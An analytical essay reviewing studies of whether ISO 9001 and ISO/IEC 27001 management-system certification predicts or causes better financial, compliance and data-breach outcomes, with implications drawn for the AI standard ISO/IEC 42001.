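# Does management-system certification predict outcomes? Evidence from ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, and what it implies for ISO/IEC 42001

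## What a management-system certificate attests and how its predictive value is tested

A management system is the set of policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organization sets objectives, acts on them, checks the results and corrects itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards, has written requirements for such systems in more than a dozen fields, some together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers artificial intelligence (AI). An organization that believes it meets one of these standards can hire an outside body to audit it. If the audit goes well, that body certifies in writing that the management system meets the requirements.

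Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), an infographic from a certification company, lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. It gives 837,978 for ISO 9001 a year earlier, but the increase probably reflects changes in reporting more than new holders. Buyers use certificates to choose suppliers and to decide who may bid for contracts, according to *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), an association of the national authorities that approve certifiers.

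A buyer who does this is predicting that certified firms will ship fewer defective parts or lose fewer customer records than other firms. Researchers have had decades to check that prediction for ISO 9001. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed for only three years, so anyone who wants to rely on it for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them) has to draw heavily on evidence from the older standards.

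### What the three standards have in common

Comparing these standards is reasonable because ISO writes them to one template. The drafting rules in ISO/IEC (2021), known as Annex SL, prescribe the same clause numbers, clause titles, core text and basic definitions for every standard that sets management-system requirements. Each committee then adds material for its own subject. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that ISO/IEC 42001 follows the pattern of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, with requirements in Clauses 4 to 10 and a plan-do-check-act cycle.

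To plan a management system that meets ISO 9001, a company that makes water pumps works out who depends on its pumps and which activities the system will cover (Clause 4). Its top managers adopt a policy and assign responsibilities (Clause 5), and the company identifies risks and sets objectives (Clause 6). It then provides people, training and documents (Clause 7) and runs its daily processes under control (Clause 8). It checks how well the system is performing (Clause 9) and uses the results to improve (Clause 10), according to QMS's *What is Annex SL?* A hospital securing patient records under ISO/IEC 27001 and a software firm managing its AI systems under ISO/IEC 42001 follow the same steps.

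ISO released a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026 (ISO, 2026). The revision does not change the loop. ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* lists process-based management, continual improvement and risk-based thinking among the principles that carry over, and DNV's *ISO 9001 revision* states that certificates to the 2015 edition remain valid until 30 September 2029. The new edition alone should therefore not make findings about the 2015 edition out of date.

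The organization largely sets its own objectives. ISO/IEC rules define a management system by its role in establishing "policies and objectives, as well as processes to achieve those objectives", and forbid committees to put product specifications, test methods or performance levels into a management-system standard. ISO 9001 therefore sets no maximum defect rate. One pump maker may aim for one leaking pump in a thousand and a competitor for one in fifty, and both can hold the certificate if they track their results and respond to them. Under ISO 9001, firms are also expected to meet their customers' requirements and the law, but if a customer never specified a leak rate, the pump maker decides what is acceptable.

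### How a firm obtains a certificate

ISO does not audit or certify anyone. A firm goes to a market of certification bodies, and ISO advises it to evaluate several before choosing. It can restrict itself to accredited ones, whose competence and independence a national authority has checked. Accreditation is optional in many countries, and IAF (2021) cautioned that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. (In 2026 IAF merged with ILAC, another accreditation association, into a body that ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification* names as Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.)

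The firm also pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for certification bodies, acknowledges that this is a potential threat to impartiality (the text is available in an identical national edition, Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017)). It bars certifiers from selling management-system consultancy or carrying out their clients' internal audits. Where a related company has advised a client, the recognized remedy is to wait two years before certifying that client. These restrictions also appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditation board uses to examine certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, along with extra rules on the competence of AI auditors. The restrictions keep certifiers from auditing their own work, but they do much less to address the threat from the fee, because a certifier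 known to be strict can still lose clients to a lenient one.

The applicant begins by proposing a scope, which lists the products, sites and activities that the certificate will cover. A company with a payments service and a research laboratory may propose only the payments service, and the rest of the certification process then excludes the laboratory.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the firm's documents, look at its sites and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch processes and read records to check whether people work as the documents describe. The firm and the auditors agree on the dates beforehand, and the firm may object to a particular auditor. The auditors assess the firm against the standard's requirements and also against what Standards Malaysia calls the "defined processes and documentation of the management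 system developed by the client", so the firm has written some of the audit criteria itself.

Auditors work from samples, and the rulebook requires them to tell the client so at the closing meeting and in the report. The uncertainty can be large. Suppose that one in twenty of the pump company's complaint records is faulty and the auditor draws twenty at random. The chance that all twenty are in order, and that the audit therefore finds nothing wrong with complaint handling, is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%.

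Auditors grade each failure to meet a requirement as a major or minor nonconformity. A major nonconformity affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results. The firm must correct it, and the certifier must verify the correction, before the firm can be certified. For a minor nonconformity, the firm only needs a correction plan that the certifier accepts. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year and a recertification audit before it expires.

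Outsiders learn little about how an audit went. On request, the certifier must disclose whether a certificate is valid, which standard it refers to, its scope and the client's location. The audit report goes to the client, and nearly everything else is confidential. A buyer therefore cannot tell a firm that passed with no findings from one that passed after months of fixing problems, and neither can a researcher who matches lists of certificates against lists of defects or breaches.

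### What the certificate leaves out

In a statement on ISO 9001, IAF and ISO say they expect that an organization with accredited certification "consistently provides products that meet customer and applicable statutory and regulatory requirements" within the scope of its certification. Because this expectation concerns outcomes, it is fair to test the certificate against them. They also state that certification does not mean that every product will conform, that the products are superior, or that anyone has certified the products themselves. A general document covering other management systems replaced this statement in 2019, according to IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019).

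Under the certifiers' rulebook, a firm may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or imply that the certificate covers sites or activities outside its scope. The audit is not a check of legal compliance, and the client remains responsible for achieving the intended results. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore concerns how an organization governs its AI work and contains no finding that a particular model is safe, accurate or secure.

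### Three accounts of what certification does

Buyers want a certificate, despite its limits, because they cannot see some things about a supplier from outside. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of how a product was made and how thoroughly its maker tested it. A certifier inspects the supplier from inside but reports only whether it passed, and researchers disagree about how informative that result is.

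According to the improvement view, certification makes firms better. A company that has to write down how it handles complaints may find that no one is responsible for them. Measurement exposes problems that staff had stopped noticing, and yearly audits keep the company from letting the fixes lapse. If this view is right, a firm's results should improve after it adopts the standard, relative to those of similar firms that did not adopt it.

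On the selection view, firms that seek certificates already differed from the rest. A well-run company already keeps good records, so it can pass an audit with little extra work, whereas a chaotic one would have to reorganise first. The certificate can then be a useful signal of a firm's existing quality even if certification changed nothing. Selection may also favour large firms and firms that attract many attackers, which may suffer more incidents however well they are run.

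According to the symbolic view, which is the most sceptical, many firms hold the certificate without using the certified practices in daily work. A restaurant kitchen with an hourly cleaning sheet, for example, has adopted it only symbolically if a cook signs all the boxes for the week on Sunday night. Cihon and colleagues call this symbol-substance decoupling and treat the resulting certificates as false positives. As remedies, they propose continuous assessment and assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's paperwork.

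Those remedies would not help a kitchen where the staff really do wipe every surface on the hour, as the sheet requires, but with a cloth that spreads bacteria. This is means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a practice faithfully but it fails to achieve its goal. Even an honest conformity audit will tend to pass this kitchen. I think this is more worrying for a young field, where nobody yet knows which practices work, than for one where good practice is settled.

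These accounts can all be true at once, for different firms or even different departments of one firm, so the evidence concerns how much each contributes.

### Prediction and causation

A certificate can predict outcomes without causing them. In an invented example, 100 well-run firms fail 5% of the time and 100 badly run firms fail 15% of the time, where a failure could be a product recall or a data breach. Certification changes nothing inside any firm.

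Suppose first that 60 of the well-run firms and 20 of the badly run ones certify. The 80 certified firms can expect 3 failures among the well-run firms and 3 among the badly run ones, a rate of 7.5%. The 120 uncertified firms can expect 2 and 12 respectively, a rate of 11.7%. A buyer who prefers certified suppliers does better because 75% of them are well run, compared with a third of the uncertified firms. The certificate is informative even though certification has not improved any firm.

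If large customers then demand certificates from every firm, and 90 firms of each kind obtain one, certified and uncertified firms both fail at a rate of 10%. The certificate no longer predicts failure, even though the firms, the auditors and the standard have not changed, because its predictive value depended on which firms chose to certify.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose certification cuts the failure rate of badly run firms from 15% to 10%, and customers press hardest for certification from the suppliers they trust least, so that 20 well-run and 80 badly run firms certify. Certification then prevents 4 expected failures, but certified firms still fail more often than the rest.

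| Who certifies | Effect on badly run firms | Certified firms fail | Other firms fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 well run, 20 badly run | None | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| 90 well run, 90 badly run | None | 10% | 10% |
| 20 well run, 80 badly run | Failure rate falls from 15% to 10% | 9% | 7% |

A buyer choosing between two suppliers only needs to know whether certification predicts better performance, whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know whether certification causes better performance, because once every firm is certified, the certificate no longer separates good firms from bad, and only a real improvement would justify the cost.

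The two questions call for different studies. Comparing the failure rates of certified and uncertified firms answers the buyer's question, at least for the market and years in the sample. To test causation, researchers follow the same firms before and after certification and compare them with similar firms that did not certify. One common form is the event study, which compares a firm's results or share price around certification with an estimate of what they would have been without it. That estimate is the weak point, because if a firm certifies in the year it hires a capable new operations chief, any improvement the chief makes will look like an effect of certification. To detect symbolic adoption, researchers using either design must also measure whether staff use the certified practices, usually through surveys or site visits, because the audit reports are confidential.

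## ISO 9001: improvement, selection or symbolic adoption

Listed companies publish accounts every year whether or not they hold a certificate, so their accounts can be used to test the improvement view directly. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, followed American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. (Older studies often use "ISO 9000", the name of the family of standards that includes ISO 9001.) They linked a registry of 21,482 certified sites to company accounts and identified 1,103 listed manufacturers with at least one certificate. Of these, 554 had enough financial data and a suitable uncertified firm for comparison.

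### Profits before and after the certificate

The study's main outcome was return on assets, which is operating income before depreciation as a percentage of a firm's assets. Preparing for a first certificate usually takes 6 to 18 months, so the baseline was set two years before certification, when most firms would not yet have begun. In the main comparison, each certified firm was matched to a firm in the same industry with a return within 10% of its own and between half and twice its assets. The estimated effect of certification is the certified firm's change in return since the baseline minus its match's change. If a certified firm's return rises from 15% to 16% while its match's falls from 15% to 12%, the estimated gain is 4 points, although the certified firm's return rose by only 1 point.

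Three years after certification, the average gain was 3.9 percentage points, or about a quarter of the certified firms' starting average return of 15.7%. Corbett and his co-authors repeated the calculation with other control groups, changing the matching criteria and using either the single closest firm or the average of all matching firms. The table gives the mean gain in percentage points by the third year, with the median in brackets.

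| Control firms matched by industry and | Single closest firm | All firms that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets and size | 3.9 (2.6) | 4.1 (3.0) |
| Return on assets only | 9.0 (3.8) | 7.0 (5.0) |
| Size only | 5.8 (3.6) | 2.3 (1.2) |

All six gains are statistically significant, but the largest mean is nearly four times the smallest. Matching on return alone probably exaggerates the effect, because it tends to select uncertified firms that were having an unusually good year, and their later fall back to normal makes the certified firms look better. Those controls had gained about a point on the certified firms in the year leading up to the baseline, which is some evidence of this. Matching on size alone is also a problem, because those controls were less profitable to begin with. The first row is the most credible, and its medians suggest that a typical firm gained somewhat less than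 4 points.

In the main comparison, firms had gained 2.1 points by the end of the year in which they were certified. Over the next three years, the average yearly changes were close to zero, at -0.3, +0.4 and -0.5 points. The total gain by year three is nevertheless 3.9 points rather than about 2, which seems to reflect a change in the sample. The data stop in 1997, so only the 147 firms that certified by 1994 have three later years on record, and their figures imply that they had already gained about 4.5 points by year two. The evidence supports a one-off gain while firms prepare for the audit, and gives little reason to think that the yearly surveillance audits add to it.

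Corbett and colleagues tested whether something else could have produced the gain by checking whether the certified firms were already pulling ahead before the baseline. They found only weak and inconsistent signs of this. They conclude that preparing for certification contributed to better results, but they think other factors probably contributed too because the gains are so large.

Smaller studies have often found weaker effects or none. Corbett and colleagues list event studies in Brazil and Spain that found no effect, and another in Spain that found a rise in share prices only on the day of certification. They attribute their positive result to a much larger database and to matching on past performance. This could reasonably explain some of the null results, since a small sample can easily miss a gain of two or three points. It is a less convincing explanation for the findings of Heras,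 Dick and Casadesús (2002), who found that more profitable Basque firms were more likely to seek certification and did not become more profitable afterwards.

### Which firms certify, and what happens next

The Basque result fits the selection view, and a much larger dataset from Slovenia shows how strong selection can be. Javorcik and Sawada's *The ISO 9000 Certification* uses accounts from 38,495 firms between 1987 and 2006, of which 668 obtained a certificate. Uncertified firms that would obtain one within three years already had about twelve times the sales and more than five times the employees of other uncertified firms in the same industry and year. They were also more profitable and 31 percentage points more likely to export.

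Simple comparisons between certified and uncertified firms are therefore almost useless for judging cause. Certified firms had about 28 times the sales of uncertified firms in the same industry and year. When Javorcik and Sawada compared each firm with itself at other times, sales were about 32% higher when the firm was certified, and the differences in wages and labour productivity were no longer statistically significant. A buyer mainly learns from the certificate that the firm was already large and established.

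To estimate the effect of certification itself, Javorcik and Sawada calculated each firm's probability of becoming certified from its characteristics in the previous year, then paired certified firms with uncertified ones with nearly the same probability and compared how each changed. The comparison covers 234 certified firms because it required complete records from the year before certification until three years after it. By the third year, certified firms' sales had grown 45% more than those of their matches, and their employment about 21% more. Labour productivity had grown 60% more, but this estimate is so imprecise that zero effect lies just inside the usual 95% range. The wage effect, about 8%, is equally uncertain.

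Much of the difference comes from declines among the uncertified firms. Among firms that exported, the certified ones sold almost exactly as much abroad in year three as before certification, while their matches' exports fell by more than 60%. Profits relative to sales rose from 0.028 to 0.032 in the certified group and fell from 0.021 to -0.017 in the control group. Corbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where many certified firms' returns rose only slightly while uncertified firms' returns dropped.

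One reading is that a certificate protects a firm in a market where customers have begun to insist on it. Another is that managers who expect orders to fall do not spend money on certification, so firms about to decline end up in the control group. Javorcik and Sawada offer some evidence against the simplest form of selection, because firms were not growing unusually fast, by their own standards, in the years before they certified. However, past growth may not reflect what managers expected for the following year, so selection remains possible. Javorcik and Sawada also acknowledge that firms may have won a lucrative contract at the same time as the certificate, or one that depended on it. They expected a larger effect in Slovenia than in richer countries because its socialist past had left its firms behind in management practice.

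The same difficulty affects the evidence on survival. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that firms adopting ISO 9001 were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, total payroll and average earnings, so workers seem to have shared in the gains. But a company close to bankruptcy is unlikely to seek certification, so some of the difference in survival would probably appear even if the standard had no effect.

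### Growth without better operations

If certification does make firms grow faster, it could do so by improving their products or by making customers trust them more. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, tried to separate these explanations using eleven years of data on American manufacturing facilities. Certified facilities grew faster after certification, but they found no significant operational improvement that could explain the growth. The growth was also greater where buyers had more difficulty learning about suppliers, as expected if the certificate works as a signal. Javorcik and Sawada object that the study does not explicitly account for facilities choosing whether to certify, although its result holds after adjusting for average growth in each industry.

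This seems to conflict with the American accounts, where the gain appeared to come from productivity. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch found that the cost of goods sold, as a share of sales, fell by 3.3 points more at certified firms than at their matches, from a starting level of about 63%. They found no lasting increase in sales relative to assets, so they concluded that firms had become more efficient rather than just winning more customers.

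However, the cost ratio also falls when a firm raises its prices. If goods that cost $63 to make sell for $105.50 instead of $100, the ratio drops by the same 3.3 points with no change in production. A certificate that reassures buyers could plausibly support a price rise of that size, and Corbett and colleagues mention relief from price pressure as a possible benefit of certification. Similarly, Javorcik and Sawada could not separate the effects of larger quantities, better products and higher markups on sales. The financial evidence for improvement is therefore weaker than it first appears, because certification could produce much of it purely as a signal to buyers.

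The timing of effects in Slovenia is perhaps the best evidence that certification both improves a firm's reputation and leads it to work better. Sales rose in the year of certification, too soon for much organizational learning, while profitability took two to three years to rise. Javorcik and Sawada attribute the early effect to reputation and the later one to continuous improvement, and they found no sign that certified firms were investing more in equipment. The timing also fits a third explanation, that customers won through the certificate, especially multinationals, taught the firms better methods.

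### Measures closer to safety

Nearly all of these outcomes are commercial, and a profitable firm can still ship dangerous products. One of the few exceptions is the Californian study's data on workplace injuries. Injury rates declined slightly among ISO 9001 adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is not a workplace-safety standard, so a weak result is unsurprising, but it suggests that a general habit of documenting and reviewing work does little to improve safety. The evidence on environmental performance is somewhat more favourable. Corbett and colleagues cite King and Lenox (2001), which found some evidence of improvement with ISO 9000.

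The medical device industry offers a more relevant measure, because an authority that the manufacturer does not pay inspects the plants. In *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (2015), Gray, Anand and Roth used US Food and Drug Administration inspections to measure how well manufacturing plants complied with required processes. They argue that compliance is the first thing ISO 9000 is meant to change, ahead of sales or profits. Inspection results also avoid two problems with company accounts, because raising prices does not improve them and they cover a plant rather than a whole corporation. Corbett and his co-authors, by contrast, had to compare certificates for individual sites with the results of entire companies. Inspections still measure process, however, and not harm to patients.

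### Certificates on paper

None of the financial studies observed whether staff used the certified practices, and Corbett and colleagues state that they ignored the depth of implementation. *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (Boiral, 2012) draws on 60 interviews about how organizations prepare for and pass audits. Boiral compares certification to a university degree that some students want more than the education. In organizations that want the certificate more than the system, people catch up on neglected paperwork shortly before the auditor arrives, as students cram for an exam, and the system matters less to them after the audit.

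Interviews like these show that symbolic adoption happens and how it gets past an auditor, but not how common it is. The 60 interviews are not a random sample of certificate holders, and people with a grievance or a good story may be more willing to talk.

A significant average gain in profit is compatible with anything from no empty certificates to a large majority of them, as a rough calculation from the American figures shows. The significance level of one test in the main comparison implies that about 93 of the 147 firms, or 63%, did better than their match over the five years. A firm with an empty certificate should have an even chance of beating its match. If firms that really use the standard always beat theirs, 63% is the expected result when 26% of firms use the standard and 74% do not (0.26 + 0.74 / 2 = 0.63). In practice, real users will sometimes lose to their match, so the share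 of empty certificates must be lower than 74%. But if better managers explain the gain, every certificate could be empty.

*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China and found that they chose how seriously to comply. They put the standard into practice more fully when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish lapses. Customers usually ask for a certificate so that they don't have to check the supplier themselves. But if every customer relies on the certificate and stops checking, the supplier loses much of its reason to do more than pass the audit.

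Auditors could provide the missing pressure, but some are stricter than others. Corbett and colleagues cite Andrews and others (2001), who found noticeable differences in how auditors interpreted ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001. Some of the causes, such as differences in training and experience, probably apply to quality audits too, so one certified firm may have faced a stricter audit than another.

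The quality of implementation affects results. Naveh and Marcus (2004) surveyed American firms and found that they gained more from ISO 9000 when they went beyond its requirements. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of profits, because pollution is close to what ISO 14001 is meant to control. Both groups held the same certificate, so a neighbour worried about a factory's emissions would have learned more from how the factory ran its system than from whether it was certified. However, a facility that implements a standard carefully is probably careful about other things too, which could explain some of the difference.

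The cleanest evidence that management practices themselves matter comes from an experiment that did not involve certification. Javorcik and Sawada describe a trial in which Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai and compared them with other randomly chosen plants. Random assignment removes the selection problem, and productivity at the assisted plants rose substantially over several months as they adopted the new practices. The consultants helped the plants change how they ran, a service that accredited certifiers are not allowed to sell to the firms they audit.

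## ISO/IEC 27001: certification and data breaches

Studies of ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, have also mostly measured financial results. Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2022), in *Information security and value creation*, followed 143 US-listed companies that obtained the certificate between 2005 and 2018. They compared each company with matched uncertified ones, starting from a baseline two years before certification, as Corbett and colleagues did for ISO 9001. The full results are in Podrecca's doctoral thesis, *ISO/IEC 27001* (2023). The table shows how much more the median certified company gained than its matches.

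| Median gain over matched companies | Baseline to certification | Next two years | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (points) | 0.8 (not significant) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Operating income per employee (dollars) | 553 (not significant) | 5,745 | 8,304 |
| Yearly sales growth (points) | 3.8 | 0.1 (not significant) | 4.9 |

### Profits and share prices

The mean gain in return on assets over the whole period was 4.1 points, almost the same as the 3.9 points found for ISO 9001. This similarity suggests that the gain may have little to do with whether a standard covers quality or security. The regressions are consistent with this, since companies in high-technology industries, where security might be expected to matter most, gained no more than others. The gain was also about 0.8 points smaller for each year later that a company was certified, which is consistent with the certificate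 distinguishing companies less as more of them held it.

The rise in sales growth is probably an artefact of the matching. For this measure, Podrecca matched each certified company with companies whose sales were growing at the same rate in the baseline year. The figures for the year before imply that the certified companies had been growing about 7 percentage points faster, on average, than their matches. Their return to normal growth would therefore look like a gain. A similar distortion affects some of the ISO 9001 comparisons. Podrecca reports no significant difference before the baseline, but the p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which would not detect a difference in this direction.

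Share prices react faster than company accounts. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm* (Deane, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 announcements made between 2005 and 2015. It used up to 255 earlier trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far they departed from that pattern on the day of the announcement and the day before. The shares rose by an average of 0.72% more than expected and did not fall back over the next 20 days. The paper multiplies this by the average company's market value to get a gain of $263 million, which is misleading because large companies gained less in percentage terms. The largest third gained only 0.40%, which was not statistically significant, while the smallest third gained 1.25%.

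*An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System Standards* (Shoraka, 2011) found no share-price reaction to certification. Differences in period and sample size could explain part of the conflict with Deane and colleagues' result. Deane and colleagues found no significant reaction before 2013, and Shoraka's data are all older than that. A related article by Tejay and Shoraka covered just 32 companies, according to *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026). With so few companies, an average rise of 0.72% would usually not be statistically significant. Özmen and her co-authors also cite a null result from 25 firms in Europe and the United States (Hsu and others, 2016), and one international study (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found that share prices fell.

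Shoraka also found that share prices fell as much after a breach at certified companies as at uncertified ones. Of the market results, this is the most closely related to security, but it reflects the damage investors expect from a breach that has already happened and doesn't show how often certified companies are breached.

The other financial results are even less relevant to whether certification prevents breaches. Share prices reflect the opinion of investors, who can see little more of a company's defences than its customers can. Deane and colleagues interpret the rise in share prices as the market's reward for "a highly functioning ISMS" (information security management system), but whether certified companies have one is in doubt. Profits are no better as a measure, since a company can lose customer records for years without noticing and remain profitable. Podrecca also checked that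 no other event had affected the companies' performance around the time of certification, and a strict version of that check would remove any company that had suffered a serious breach.

### The missing comparison of breach rates

A direct test would compare how often certified and uncertified organizations are breached. *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023) describes a German survey in which organizations that had adopted the standard reported incidents more often than the others. Of the 53 adopters, 16 (30%) reported an incident, compared with 28 of the other 127 organizations (22%). Among those that answered either yes or no, the shares were 47% and 28%. Mirtsch nevertheless writes that adopters had fewer breaches, perhaps because 16 is smaller than the 44 incidents in the whole sample. Özmen and colleagues (June 2026) also cite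 the survey as showing fewer breaches among certified organizations.

The survey does not show that the standard causes breaches either. Only 20 of the 53 adopters held a certificate, and the published figures do not separate them from the other adopters. The question covered past incidents, so some organizations may have adopted the standard because of an earlier incident. A fifth of adopters left the question blank, compared with 6% of the others.

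The research that Özmen and colleagues review includes no sound comparison of breach rates. *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard* (Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and broader review, doesn't include one either. It covers 96 works published up to November 2020, but only three focus on the standard's impact. Two of those are share-price studies and the third is purely conceptual. The closest to a direct measurement is Toftegaard's analysis of the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. According to NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the analysis predicts that certification has a positive effect for small operators and a negative one for large operators, and is inconclusive for those in between.

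The gap exists partly because nobody has a complete list of certificates or breaches. ISO does not collect the names of certified firms, so Podrecca had to find them through press announcements. Companies are reluctant to admit breaches, and some never discover them. A company that starts monitoring its systems properly to pass an audit may detect intrusions it would previously have missed, so its recorded breaches could go up while its security improves.

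Certified companies also differ from others in how attractive they are to attackers. In an analysis of German firms' websites, Mirtsch (2021) found that larger and more innovative firms were more likely to hold the certificate, and that almost half of the certified firms provided information and communications services. Such firms hold more data worth stealing. Many companies have also been breached before they certify. Of the 111 that Deane and colleagues studied, 31 already appeared in a public database of breaches when they announced their certificates. A researcher who counted those breaches without checking their dates would wrongly attribute them to certification.

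Even with perfect records, studies of breaches would need much larger samples than the financial studies used. Suppose that 5% of uncertified firms suffer a serious breach each year and that certification halves the risk. A study of one year's breaches would need about 900 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If certification cut the risk only from 5% to 4%, the study would need about 6,700 firms in each group.

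### Security controls in Israeli firms

A survey in Israel shows how researchers can account for firms that invest in security after a breach. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses data that Israel's national statistics office collected in 2020 and 2021. The law required firms to answer, and 81% did. They reported which of 20 security controls they used and whether they had had to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months.

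In a simple regression on these data, adjusted for firm size, industry and internet use, each additional security control was associated with a 2.3-point higher probability of an incident, probably because firms add controls after an attack or when they expect one.

To get around this, Gandal and his co-authors used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many controls a firm uses but is otherwise unconnected to its incidents. They chose a government directive on cyber defence from June 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew about it, 384 said they had implemented it fully. The directive came out at least two years before the incidents in the survey, so firms that followed it had probably added their controls before those incidents.

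Firms that had fully implemented the directive used 15.8 controls on average, and 42% had an incident. The other firms used 14.7 controls on average, and 49% had an incident. If the extra 1.1 controls account for the whole 7-point difference, each control lowers the probability of an incident by about 6 percentage points. After adjusting for the firms' characteristics, the estimate is 4.7 points.

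Gandal and colleagues also looked at six basic controls:

- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor authentication
- malware detection
- software that the manufacturer still supports
- encryption

Having all six is estimated to cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42% for large, high-revenue firms that sell online and use cloud services.

The size of this effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the 38-point reduction runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The estimates are significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which makes the reasonable assumption that controls do not make matters worse.

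The method also requires the directive to have affected incidents only through the number of controls. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and think it reasonable to assume that vigilance affects incidents only through controls. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a vigilant firm probably also configures its systems better and responds faster to warnings, and the estimated effect of controls includes those benefits. They acknowledge that some firms may have followed the directive because of an attack, but argue that this makes their estimate conservative. The outcome measure is also broad, since "incidents" included attempted attacks, and only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm.

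Still, this is better evidence that security measures work than any available for the certificate. For ISO/IEC 27001 to reduce breaches in the same way, certification would have to lead firms to use controls they would otherwise have neglected. The Israeli study did not test this. Culot and colleagues found few studies of how far firms put the standard into practice, though some describe firms that adopted it only cosmetically, as some firms have done with ISO 9001.

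The evidence that auditors see may also be unreliable. In March 2026 the compliance company Delve faced allegations of producing near-identical ISO/IEC 27001 evidence and SOC 2 reports for different clients. (SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls.) Delve denied the allegations. Compliance companies routinely work from templates, so shared wording alone would prove little, but identical test results for clients with different systems would be much harder to explain.

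### South Korea's certified companies

South Korea has published a count of certified companies that have had data breaches, a figure missing elsewhere. Its ISMS-P certification scheme covers information security and personal data and is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* (December 2025) reported that 27 of the 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches. The authorities had never revoked a certificate. The count followed a year of large breaches, the biggest of which exposed the data of 33.7 million customers of the online retailer Coupang. SK Telecom, KT, Lotte Card and the bookseller Yes24 also held ISMS-P certificates when they were hacked, according to Bizhankook.

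These cases show that a certified company can suffer a very large breach, but the 10% figure is almost useless for judging whether certification helps without the rate for uncertified companies, which nobody has published. If that rate were 20% over the same period, certified companies would have been breached half as often, and if it were 5%, twice as often. The companies compared would also have to be similar in size and in the data they hold, because a telephone company with millions of subscribers is a much more attractive target than a typical Korean business. The reported count also has no stated period and includes breaches "of varying scale".

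A count of breached companies also ignores differences in certificate scope. SK Telecom's certificate covered only customer services such as its T World and T Membership sites, whereas Coupang's covered "Coupang services" as a whole. A breach elsewhere in SK Telecom's business is therefore not evidence about a certified system in the way a breach at Coupang is.

The difference in scope also mattered for fines. Under Korean law, a company's efforts to protect personal data can reduce a fine by up to 50% at one stage of the calculation, and holding a certificate can count as one of those efforts. SK Telecom did not qualify because its certificate's scope was too narrow, while Coupang stood a better chance if it kept its certificate. The rule gives companies a reason to hold a broad certificate whether or not it makes them safer.

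The press also reported a much more alarming figure of 75%, which is not usable. In October 2025, Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"* (2025) reported a lawmaker's data on companies certified under ISMS, the related scheme without the personal-data requirements. A subheading describes breaches at these companies as "up 75%", but the text gives 75% as the rate of breaches. The article also says breaches at all private companies rose by more than 50%, whereas official figures show that reported incidents rose by only 15%, from 899 in the first half of 2024 to 1,034 a year later, according to a law firm's summary, Shin & Kim's *MSIT Announces 1H 2025 Domestic Cyber Threat Trends Report* (2025).

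Someone may have divided the count for half of 2025 by the count for all of 2024. South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026) gives 1,887 incidents for 2024, and 1,034 is 55% of that. If the 75% came from the same calculation, it is neither a breach rate nor an increase.

The committee criticised ISMS and ISMS-P as annual checklist inspections, and in April 2026 the government announced reforms (Shin & Kim, 2026). Auditors will have to test systems on site, including by penetration testing, in which they try to break in as an attacker would. Before the main audit, they will check a few essentials, and companies must fix any failings before they can proceed. The essentials include password controls, encryption and the patching of known vulnerabilities, which are all close to items on the Israeli list of basic controls. The new audits should therefore provide more direct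 evidence of a company's defences than its documents do.

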